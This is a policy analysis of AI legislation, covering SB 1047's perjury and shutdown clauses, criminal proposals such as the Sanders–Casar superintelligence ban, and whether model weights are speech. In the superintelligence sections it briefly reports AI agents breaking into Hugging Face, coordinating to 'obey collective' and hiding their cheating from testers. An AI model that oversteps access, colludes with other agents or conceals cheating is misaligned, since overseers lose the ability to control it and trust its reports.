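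California's government has since proposed rules that would reach well beyond the largest developers. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for independent testing and for baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". If the legislature adopted that wording without a size test, the law would cover startups regardless of how much they spent on computing.

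## Could SB 1047 have sent developers to prison?

The campaign's best-known warning was that developers could go to prison. In its June 2024 letter, Y Combinator wrote that, because of the bill's penalty of perjury, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of what they had built. It called this a product liability standard that no other product had to meet, Silicon Republic reported. Others went further, including a critic quoted by Brookings, who claimed that the state could "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

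Both claims were false. SB 1047 did not make it a crime to build or release a model, unlike the ban on superintelligence that two members of Congress proposed in 2026. The bill exposed people to prison only if they lied in sworn filings to the state. But a16z later reasonably objected that some of those filings called for predictions as well as facts.

### What developers had to swear

Politico reported on Y Combinator's letter on 21 June, a day after Wiener had amended the bill. Luther Lowe, the accelerator's head of public policy, said the letter had come together in less than 48 hours, so the founders may have been working from the previous version, dated 5 June. That version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) provided for three filings under penalty of perjury:

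- Before training, a company could claim a "limited duty exemption" from many of the bill's duties if its model would be no more capable than one that clearly lacked dangerous abilities. It had to swear to the basis for this claim.
- Within 30 days of putting a model into commercial or public use, a company had to certify that it had complied with the bill, and report its testing methods and results.
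- Every year, a company without an exemption had to certify its compliance again. It had to describe any hazardous capabilities that its model had or "may reasonably possess", and assess the risk that its safety protocol would not prevent harm.

SB 1047 would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign the yearly certification. Ordinary programmers and researchers would not have signed it, and companies that had not trained a covered model would have had nothing to file.

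The exemption may explain some of the confusion. It was invalid if the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk, so a company could break the law by failing to anticipate something. But the company would then have been subject to the bill's ordinary duties, which the attorney general would have enforced through civil suits. A developer that made a good-faith error could still comply by reporting it within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until it met the other requirements.

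Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* complained that companies had to certify a model's safety before they had begun to test it. This was partly true of the exemption, but companies did not have to claim it. The 20 June amendments removed the exemption and the only sworn filing due before training. The 3 July version of the bill kept the other two filings. By then, the signing officer also had to explain how they had verified compliance, including which materials they had reviewed and what testing supported the certification.

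### The elements of perjury

Perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. For a signed document, a prosecutor has to prove that:

- the person signed it under penalty of perjury;
- it contained a false statement;
- the statement was material, meaning that it could have influenced the decision it was meant to inform;
- the person made the statement willfully, knowing that it was false.

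Most of the dispute was about the last element. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener called the jail claim "categorically false" and a scare tactic. He wrote that "good faith mistakes are not perjury," and neither are incorrect predictions about a model's performance.

California's Penal Code complicates this slightly by treating an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement they know to be false. A sincere but mistaken belief is still a defence, but a careful officer would write "our tests found no sign of this ability" rather than "the model does not have this ability".

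Suppose an officer certifies that a new model gives no useful help with making a pathogen, and the results of every test in the company's protocol support the statement. Six months later, a criminal gets the model to help by a method nobody had tried. The officer's statement was wrong, but it is not perjury because the officer believed it and had good reason to. The attorney general might still bring a civil suit if the testing was careless.

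Another officer's certification covers pathogens and attacks on power grids, but leaves out the model's ability to sabotage chemical plants because nobody at the company thought of it. Y Combinator described this case. The officer did not know the filing was incomplete, so again there is no perjury. The officer would have risked more by swearing that the list was complete.

A third officer has read a report showing that the model gave working instructions for an attack in 12 of 40 trials, but certifies that it gave none. This is perjury, because the officer knows the sworn statement is false and the state would rely on it to judge whether the model was safe.

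It is less clear whether an officer could have gone to prison for deliberately leaving out a serious risk they knew about, because an omission is not a false statement. But the officer also had to certify that the company had complied with the bill, which required it to describe such risks. A prosecutor could have argued that this part of the certification was a lie.

Chamber of Progress quoted an example from Dean Ball, then a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, in which an attacker with poor English asks a model for a professional-sounding email and uses it to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. Ball wrote that the model's developers "might be investigated for perjury", which he compared to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. But perjury requires a false sworn statement, and Ball did not identify one. A closer comparison would be a Ford executive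 who swears that the Mustang's brakes passed a test they had failed.

One of the opponents' descriptions was much more accurate. The introduction to *SB 1047*, a16z's interview with Midha, warned that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new state agency could put a developer in jail, which is correct if the developer does so knowingly.

### Swearing to uncertain judgements

The opponents' best argument is in a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the firm's August letter to Wiener. The firm conceded that he was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but objected to what officers would have to swear to. The July text would have required them to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms that a model might reasonably cause, and to assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent those harms. Experts can disagree about both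 even when they have seen the same test results.

DeepLearning.AI, the education company that Andrew Ng founded, similarly argued in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that leading researchers did not agree on how to protect models against misuse. It was therefore unclear, the company said, how a team of developers could declare under penalty of perjury that it had protected its model.

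The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis that strongly supported the bill, shows how difficult some of these judgements would have been. A developer would have remained responsible for copies of its model that others had fine-tuned with up to nearly a third of the computing power needed for a new covered model. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of all such copies. According to OpenAI, fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. An officer would have had to swear to an assessment of the harm that altered copies might do, including copies not yet made.

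a16z exaggerated in two places. It wrote that officers might face criminal liability if they left out some dire consequence, "regardless of likelihood". This is close to Y Combinator's mistake, and the bill asked only for harms that a model "may reasonably cause or enable". The firm also complained that developers would have to certify risks under oath before their products were commercially available. By August that was out of date, because the first certification was due within 30 days after release.

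But an honest officer could still have had reason to worry. One team might report that the risk of a cyberattack is negligible, while a tester on another team emails the officer that the safeguards do not work. If the officer believes the first team and certifies that the risk is low, and a disaster follows, a prosecutor could present the email as evidence that the officer knew the certification was false. A jury might well acquit, but only after the officer had spent years and a great deal of money on the case.

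Brookings noted a related fear that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the perjury clause. The bill left civil enforcement almost entirely to the attorney general, but perjury is an ordinary crime that California's elected district attorneys can prosecute in their own counties. After a catastrophe, some of them would have been under strong public pressure to charge somebody.

Wiener pointed out that people already risk perjury when they complete a tax return or apply for a driver's licence. Tax returns also contain estimates, such as the value of a donated painting, and few honest taxpayers go to prison over them. But taxpayers have detailed rules and decades of court decisions to guide them, whereas AI developers had no standard safety tests for judging the risks of a new model.

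According to Brookings, California prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win convictions, because intent is so hard to prove. The threat serves mainly to emphasise that people should tell the truth. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explained that perjury means a deliberate lie and that people who feared prison for a mistake had misunderstood the law. An honest officer therefore had little chance of going to prison. The same evidence suggests that the clause would not have deterred a dishonest officer much, so removing it would have weakened the bill only slightly.

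### Would an oath have made companies less candid?

a16z predicted that the certifications would end up telling the state very little. Startups would hire lawyers, and the lawyers would advise them to include "a litany of risks" to protect themselves. If a filing lists 200 dangers, a reader cannot tell which two of them actually worry the company's engineers.

The firm said this had already happened under other disclosure laws, and cited an accounting study by Joost Impink and colleagues. They found that, above a certain level, more financial disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. The study supports the claim that long disclosures are hard to use, but it is not evidence that an oath makes them longer, which was the point in dispute.

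Perjury law gives companies only a modest reason to pad their filings, because it punishes false statements, not forgetting to mention a risk. Vague filings would probably have been a bigger problem than padded ones. Investigators could check a statement that the model completed 3 of 20 simulated attacks, but nobody could prove that "the model may pose cybersecurity risks" is false. An officer might also discourage staff from putting bad news in writing, because an officer who never learned of a problem would be hard to convict of lying about it.

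The July text made some of this harder. A certification had to include the outcome of the company's risk assessment and describe the testing behind it. The safety protocol had to describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Only a few companies would have sent certifications to the Frontier Model Division, so it would have had time to notice an evasive one and alert the attorney general.

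An oath can also make a company more honest. An engineer whose manager wants to leave out a bad test result can point out that the chief technology officer will have to swear to the report. This works well for facts, such as which tests the company ran and what the results were, but it mostly encourages people to hedge their predictions. The real fault in SB 1047's drafting was that it put both in the same sworn document.

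### The August amendment

On 15 August, the Assembly's appropriations committee voted 11 to 3 to approve amendments that removed the penalty of perjury, according to the bill-tracking site Plural Policy. The amendments replaced sworn certifications with "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the attorney general. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that the bill now imposed "no new criminal liability". Existing law on false documents would apply instead. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that a false statement could now lead only to civil penalties.

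Some opponents treated the amendment as an admission that the earlier bill could have sent developers to prison. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* called the amendment a genuine improvement, but claimed that researchers would have been arrested under the earlier text for publishing open-source models, and that Wiener had denied this. It also complained that the bill would still fine researchers "enough to bankrupt any individual or small company". The bill had never made publication a crime, and its fines for developers applied only to those that had trained or extensively fine-tuned a very expensive model.

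The newsletter had a better case against Wiener's denials. In a July letter, he dismissed the fear of "criminal exposure that simply does not exist in the bill". He was talking about honest mistakes, and he acknowledged in the letter that people who lied to the government could face criminal liability. But his phrase was too sweeping, since according to its official summary, the bill expanded "the scope of the crime of perjury". From the New World also quoted a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that this expansion could cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars in extra incarceration. The estimate shows that the legislature expected the clause to have some effect, but it does not suggest that anyone would have gone to jail for failing to foresee a crime.

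Supporters thought Wiener had given way to a misunderstanding. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely called Y Combinator's claim "flatly untrue". He also criticised a16z for warning of criminal liability "in some cases" without explaining that those cases involved deliberate lies. Brookings listed the jail claim among four misrepresentations of the bill, some of which had helped bring about its amendments. It expected the change to make little practical difference because perjury convictions are rare.

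The amendment does not prove that Y Combinator was right, since a bill's author can remove a clause because it is unpopular. But it did fix part of the problem a16z had identified, by removing the new threat of prison and the opening for local prosecutors. A senior officer still had to sign a statement about the company's compliance, and a false one could have legal consequences, so the company's lawyers would still have had reason to word it cautiously.

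Wiener's next bill, SB 53, prohibits false or misleading statements about risk but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A similar provision in SB 1047 would have answered much of a16z's objection while keeping the criminal penalty for deliberate lies. The 5 June text of SB 1047 had protected good-faith errors about the limited duty exemption, but that protection disappeared along with the exemption.

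## Proposals that would make AI development or publication a crime

Under SB 1047, an executive could have gone to prison for lying to the state about a model, but not for building or releasing one. Other proposals would have imposed prison terms for developing AI, publishing it or exchanging it with China. Two of them appeared in spring 2024, shortly before Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail. These proposals may have made that warning easier to believe, although Wiener proposed neither. In September 2026, two members of Congress made the harshest proposal, a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

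### Two proposals from 2024

In 2022 the US State Department hired a small company, Gladstone AI, to study the security risks of advanced AI. The company published its recommendations in March 2024. It wanted Congress to ban training any model above a compute limit set by a new federal agency, and to require government permission for models somewhat below the limit. As an example, it suggested a limit just above the computing power used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. TIME reported that the company also urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail time for offenders.

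These were a contractor's recommendations, not government policy, and Congress did not take them up. To enact them, Congress would still have had to decide what a prosecutor must prove and how long a sentence could be. But a ban on publishing model weights would have gone much further than SB 1047's conditions on release.

A month later, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a complete model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have set up a federal agency to issue permits for the most advanced systems, with a quick exemption for narrow tools such as fraud detection. The permit rules would have been enforced with civil and criminal penalties. No member of Congress introduced the bill.

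Supporters of criminal penalties usually argue that a rich company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. A company that expects to earn $5 billion from a model will accept a $30 million fine, but its chief executive would have to serve a prison sentence personally. However, the threat of prison works badly when the law is unclear, because the most careful people stop first. A university researcher with no lawyer may abandon a lawful project, while a company with a large legal department finds out exactly what the law allows.

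### Hawley's bill on exchange with China

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act on 29 January 2025, nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled some of the best American ones.

Hawley's bill would have banned importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China and exporting American AI technology to China. Violators would have faced the penalties of the Export Control Reform Act, the main American law on sensitive exports. An individual who breaks that law "willfully" can get up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The bill would also have banned much joint research with Chinese institutions, with fines of up to $100 million for companies.

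Critics warned that Americans could go to prison for downloading DeepSeek's R1 model. A court would first have had to decide that a download counts as an import, which is plausible but not certain. Prosecutors would also have had to prove willfulness, which usually means that the person knew their conduct was illegal. A student who had never heard of the law would therefore have had a good defence, unlike a startup founder who downloaded R1 after a lawyer's warning.

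Hawley's bill stalled in committee. It was more a trade measure than a safety bill, since it would have outlawed even a harmless Chinese translation model without restricting dangerous American models. It would also have hurt many venture-backed businesses. In July 2026, nearly 200 companies asked the Trump administration to preserve access to Chinese open-weight models, which the bill would have criminalized.

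### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The Senate version is S. 5493. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a British bill also seeks a ban.

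The Sanders bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*).

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had tightened the first test before they introduced the bill. Their summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and Axios noted that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason about as well as a person. Prosecutors could have argued that Astra was illegal superintelligence under the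 summary's wording. They would have a harder case under the introduced bill, which requires a system to do better than people.

The bill's separate ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" matters more for existing models. It defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Reason, a libertarian magazine, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the following among them:

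- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers;
- the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- the capacity to deceive humans;
- the capacity to modify its own functions.

In their September announcements, the sponsors also promised action against systems that can subvert shutdown commands. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any one of the six characteristics, and the ban on deployment covers a company's internal use as well as sales to customers.

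A separate part of the bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. The bill's official summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

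*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases. The sponsors' summary of the bill also includes a "corporate death penalty," which usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business.

The sponsors argued that they were holding companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quoted Meta, which had said in 2025 that it would "stop development" of a model it could not operate safely, and OpenAI, which had said it would "halt further development". Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026. The press release also described the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, one of which had written to the others, "We should obey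 collective". The incident is good evidence that companies can lose control of their agents. But a company that promises to stop if it lacks safeguards has not agreed to a permanent ban or to prison terms for its engineers.

Some employees of the leading laboratories supported the bill anyway, in statements that Cappelletti quoted. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who researches safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and objected to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

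Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Unless both chambers pass it by 3 January 2027, when that Congress ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Are models already in use illegal under the bill?

Del Schlangen argued in Reason in November that the bill would outlaw the models that frontier laboratories run today. He relied on the sponsors, who said when they introduced the bill that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both abilities as precursors.

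Schlangen also cited the nonprofit evaluator METR, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI use in research and development. Lawyers could argue over whether a doubling amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen pointed out that a model that automates research is covered regardless of the size of the effect.

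He is right on any ordinary reading. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had the capacity to hack, and they hid their cheating from the people running the test. A defence lawyer might argue that a model that still needs human direction has not "automated" research, but that argument would not apply to the other characteristics. A court might even read "deceive" to cover a program that bluffs at poker.

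The sponsors may not regard this as a mistake, because they want to stop the most advanced AI work now. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The ban would probably not cover a medical model that predicts the shapes of proteins. But it might cover a general-purpose model that a hospital uses to summarise patients' notes, because it can also be used for hacking, even if the hospital never uses it that way.

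The word "possess" has serious consequences for open-weight models. A company that runs a closed model can withdraw it when the ban starts, but everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model with one of the listed characteristics would possess a banned system, including a student with a copy on an old hard drive. Whether the student could go to prison would depend on the state of mind the prosecution had to prove.

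Schlangen's other main objection was that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, someone is usually reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway without a good reason. The student who has never heard that the model can hack is not reckless. But a laboratory manager might learn from a tester that a new model may be able to speed up AI research greatly, and approve further training before anyone has checked. If the model turns out to have that ability, the manager may have committed a crime without intending to build anything illegal.

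Recklessness is a reasonable test when people can recognise the danger, as a driver speeding past a school can. It works less well for AI because researchers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and testers disagree about what their results mean. It is also a lower bar for criminal liability than SB 1047's perjury clause, which covered only knowingly false statements.

The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence adds to the uncertainty. American courts can strike down a criminal law as too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. The six listed characteristics are clearer than the general phrase, but "greatly accelerate" has no measurable meaning yet. Congress could improve it by naming a test and a score. However, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure AI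 abilities and feared that authoritarians could "play games with the rules".

Schlangen also objected that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weaker, because the law often punishes people for creating a grave danger before anyone gets hurt. Police can arrest someone for building a bomb, for example, before it explodes. The main difficulty is deciding which models are comparably dangerous.

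### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sanders and Casar defended the 20-year maximum as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons", but the comparison is loose. Under the Atomic Energy Act, knowingly taking part in developing or possessing an atomic weapon without authority carries a sentence of 25 years to life. The 20-year figure matches the penalty for a different federal crime, helping the weapons programme of a "foreign terrorist power". Both nuclear offences also require more proof of guilty knowledge than the proposal does.

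| Law or proposal | Conduct | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Developing or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowing | 25 years to life |
| Federal law on foreign weapons programmes | Taking part in or supporting a terrorist power's weapons programme | Willful or knowing | Up to 20 years |
| Hawley's 2025 bill | Importing AI technology from China or exporting it there | Willful | Up to 20 years |
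| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Violating the bans or the pause | Recklessness can be enough | Up to 20 years |

The proposed prison sentence is shorter than the one for building an atomic weapon, but the crime would be easier to commit. Someone building an atomic weapon needs rare materials that inspectors can track, and can hardly be mistaken about the purpose of the work. A developer may train a model to draft contracts and correct homework, and the same model may also help with AI research.

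The sponsors' better argument is that punishing the makers of a superintelligent system would be useless after it had permanently taken power from people, as it would be after a nuclear war. This supports a strict rule against building such a system, if the danger is real and the rule identifies the right systems. It gives much less support to 20 years in prison for possessing a model that has one ability on a list.

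Sanders told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan had been "smart enough" to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the United States could reach a similar agreement with China on AI. The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not any were reached. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an agreement. Their objection is stronger here than it was against SB 1047, because safety tests might delay an American laboratory by weeks, while the pause would stop its advanced work for as long as Congress and the president took to build a new department.

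### Casar's narrower bill

In November 2026 Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support.

A bill about recursive self-improvement alone could drop the new department, the general pause and most of the list of characteristics, but it would keep the characteristic that is hardest to define. When asked on the podcast how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the bill he had introduced, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it, according to Reason. If Congress copied the phrase about automating or accelerating research, a much shorter law would still ban the best current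 models.

Congress could instead ban an activity, such as letting an AI system train a more capable successor without human approval at stated points. A hospital could then keep using a model capable of AI research, because only the unapproved training would be a crime. Engineers would know what the law prohibited, although inspectors would need access to the laboratories' records to enforce it, and a company might reduce human approval to a click on a button.

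Marcus, who had defended SB 1047 against Fei-Fei Li's criticisms, opposed the Sanders–Casar plan the day it came out, although he favoured a federal AI agency and thought a temporary pause might be necessary. He called a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He preferred narrower language from the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which would let companies build more capable systems only after showing a competent independent authority that they could control them. A developer could then earn permission through better safety research, whereas under the bill only another act of Congress could lift the ban.

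The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, took a similar position. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach". On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards institute write voluntary guidelines for using AI agents, according to Common Dreams. Because the guidelines would be voluntary, the bill avoids almost every problem with criminal law, but it gives careless companies no new reason to comply.

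### Investors and open-source groups

The venture capital firms and open-source groups that fought SB 1047 had already rejected the idea behind the ban. Midha demanded no liability at the model level, which would rule out making it a crime to develop a model. The signatories of the July 2026 joint statement opposed prohibiting open weights, so they would almost certainly oppose prison terms for possessing some of them.

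These groups also have a stronger case than they had in 2024, when a16z complained that SB 1047 would discourage investment by creating uncertain liability. S. 5493 lists funding among the banned acts, so an investor in a laboratory whose model had a listed characteristic could violate the law directly. An investor might be able to show that it did not know what the model could do, but a partner who had read a worrying report could not claim ignorance, and venture capitalists often sit on their companies' boards and hear about test results.

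The argument about fixed costs matters less here, because neither a startup nor Google could make a banned system legal by spending more on lawyers or compliance. The charter system that would follow the pause does raise the concern again, since large companies could afford long applications more easily than startups.

Restrictions on possessing and publishing models would be hardest for open-source developers to follow. A company can keep its model private while it waits for a regulator's approval, but a volunteer project has no private version to sell in the meantime. It might also have hundreds of contributors in different countries and nobody authorized to sign an application for all of them.

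These groups generally prefer voluntary rules, but Casar said that letting companies make commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for binding rules on testing, but people do not face 20 years in prison for possessing most other industries' products.

### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to restrict speech. If publishing a model's weights is speech, a law that imprisons people for it faces a much harder test in court than an ordinary safety rule. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considered it unsettled whether publishing weights is speech.

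The closest precedents involve encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. In the early 1990s the government classed strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Posting the code online counted as exporting it, because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written.

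A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas. The licensing rules therefore acted as a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence on vague national security grounds, with no firm deadline and no review by a judge. But the court stressed that its decision was narrow: "We do not hold that all software is expressive."

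Later that year the court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could hear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the larger panel never decided the case. The withdrawn opinion therefore has no binding force, although many people believe Bernstein's case settled that "code is speech".

Another appeals court reached a lasting decision in April 2000, in the case of Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption programs for his course. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that code also does things, and that the government may have good reasons to regulate what it does. They sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It agreed that the program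 was speech, but found that the law was aimed at what the program did.

Weights are further from ordinary speech than any of these programs. A programmer can learn how Bernstein's method works by reading his code, but nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading billions of numbers. In most cases no person chose any of those numbers, and people download weights mainly to run them.

The argument for protecting weights as speech is that publishing them is still part of a scientific exchange. Researchers study weights to learn how models represent facts, and publish modified versions so that others can check their results. A star catalogue also consists mostly of numbers produced by instruments, and a ban on publishing one would clearly raise a free-speech problem. A court might therefore protect weights to some extent, while treating a model's ability to help with an attack as a function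 that the government may regulate.

In that case the court would probably use the test from United States v. O'Brien, a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card. The government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it must not restrict more speech than it needs to. Preventing a biological attack easily satisfies the first requirement. A ban on every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would have trouble meeting the second, because many such models may be harmless. A ban limited to models that had, in tests, given working help with a weapon would be much more likely to meet it.

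Training, funding and private use are harder to describe as speech than publication is. Opponents could argue that banning training would evade the First Amendment just as banning ink would, but a court would probably treat limits on training runs as regulation of an industrial process. S. 5493 is therefore most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge where it would stop people from publishing weights. Its vagueness is a problem for all its criminal penalties, whether or not weights are speech.

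### A licence that could survive in court

Vagle argued that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though nobody yet knows whether they are necessary. This is sensible, because courts could strike down a law without them after years of litigation, and including them from the start would place little burden on the government.

The standard protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas showed them. Together with later cases, it suggests that a licensing rule for weights should:

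- set specific grounds for refusal, such as a measured ability to help make a biological weapon, instead of leaving officials to judge what serves national security;
- give the agency a short, fixed deadline;
- make the agency go to court if it wants to stop a release, and prove its case there;
- guarantee a quick decision from a judge.

The law should also exempt papers, source code and public discussion of a model, so that it restricts only the files that give people the dangerous ability.

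Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March and the agency has 30 days to test it (these deadlines are invented). If the agency finds nothing dangerous, the developer can publish on 31 March. If it finds that the model gives working instructions for making a pathogen, it must sue by that date, and the developer must withhold the weights for another 30 days while a judge decides. The developer would risk prosecution only by publishing during the review or after losing in court, so it would know before any release whether publishing was a crime.

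The film cases are a poor analogy for model weights in one respect. A censorship board that misses its deadline lets a cinema show an indecent film for a few weeks, while an AI agency that misses its deadline may let a dangerous model spread around the world permanently. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the agency enough staff and allowing a judge to grant one short extension for unfinished tests. Letting the agency delay without limit would better protect against a dangerous release, but the rule would closely resemble the encryption licences that Bernstein challenged.

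## Can an openly released model meet safety duties?

SB 1047 let developers publish a model's weights without the state's permission, as long as they met the bill's safety duties. Critics said no open-weight developer could meet them, because the bill required a way to shut the model down and nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers. That was a plausible reading of the bill in February 2024, but amendments had made it wrong by the end of August. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care over what other people might do with a model after altering it, and the amendments left unclear what that meant for a developer who gives the weights away.

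### The shutdown clause, version by version

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it, defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". It did not specify which person. If Wiener meant the developer, the definition excluded copies that other people had downloaded. If he meant anyone, an open-weight developer would have needed a way to switch off copies all over the world, which is impossible.

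The AI Alliance feared the broader reading. In its May statement, it complained that the bill did not specify how a shutdown could work once a third party had downloaded a model. Versions of the bill from before June did not clearly require developer control, though Brookings later wrote that earlier versions had "unambiguously required" it.

On 5 June, Wiener replaced "a person" in the bill with the original developer and the operators of computing clusters. He also excluded models that people had received under a standard licence, meaning one granted without discretion or negotiation, as most open licences are. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* described this as an answer to supporters of open models. The state's chamber of commerce, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the exclusion "unnecessarily difficult to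 interpret". The criticism was fair, because the exclusion did not use the definition of an open-source model already in the bill.

The 20 June amendments dropped the licence wording and defined a full shutdown as stopping "any" of three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", or all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee explained that developers could now build the shutdown into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of the model itself, and told open-source developers they could "rest easy". But the definition mentioned control only for derivatives. The European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the bill listed "a covered model" without that limit. The word "any" was also a mistake because, read literally, it let a developer comply by being able to halt only a training run.

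In August, Wiener changed "any" to "all" and limited the clause to covered models "controlled by a developer".

| Version | What a developer had to be able to stop | Copies that others had downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | The model, its copies and derivatives on computers held by "a person" | Possibly included |
| 5 June | Copies held by the original developer or a cluster operator, except under standard licences | Excluded for most open models |
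| 20 June | Training, "a covered model", or derivatives the developer controlled | Probably excluded, but unclear |
| Final text | Training, and all models and derivatives the developer controlled | Excluded |

### Li's and a16z's objections

a16z wrote to Wiener on 2 August, when the June wording still applied. Wiener had said that the shutdown duty covered only models within the developer's control. a16z replied that this limit applied only to derivatives, so the duty covered every covered model, "whether in the control of the developer or not".

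a16z was right about the clause's literal wording. But the bill counted even an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so a copy on a student's laptop was a derivative outside the developer's control, and the clause did not apply to it. On this reading, "a covered model" meant the original in the developer's own hands. A court would probably have preferred this reading, which matched the committee's stated purpose. a16z still had good reason to ask for clearer wording, because a company that had just spent $100 million on a model would not want its right to publish to depend on an inference.

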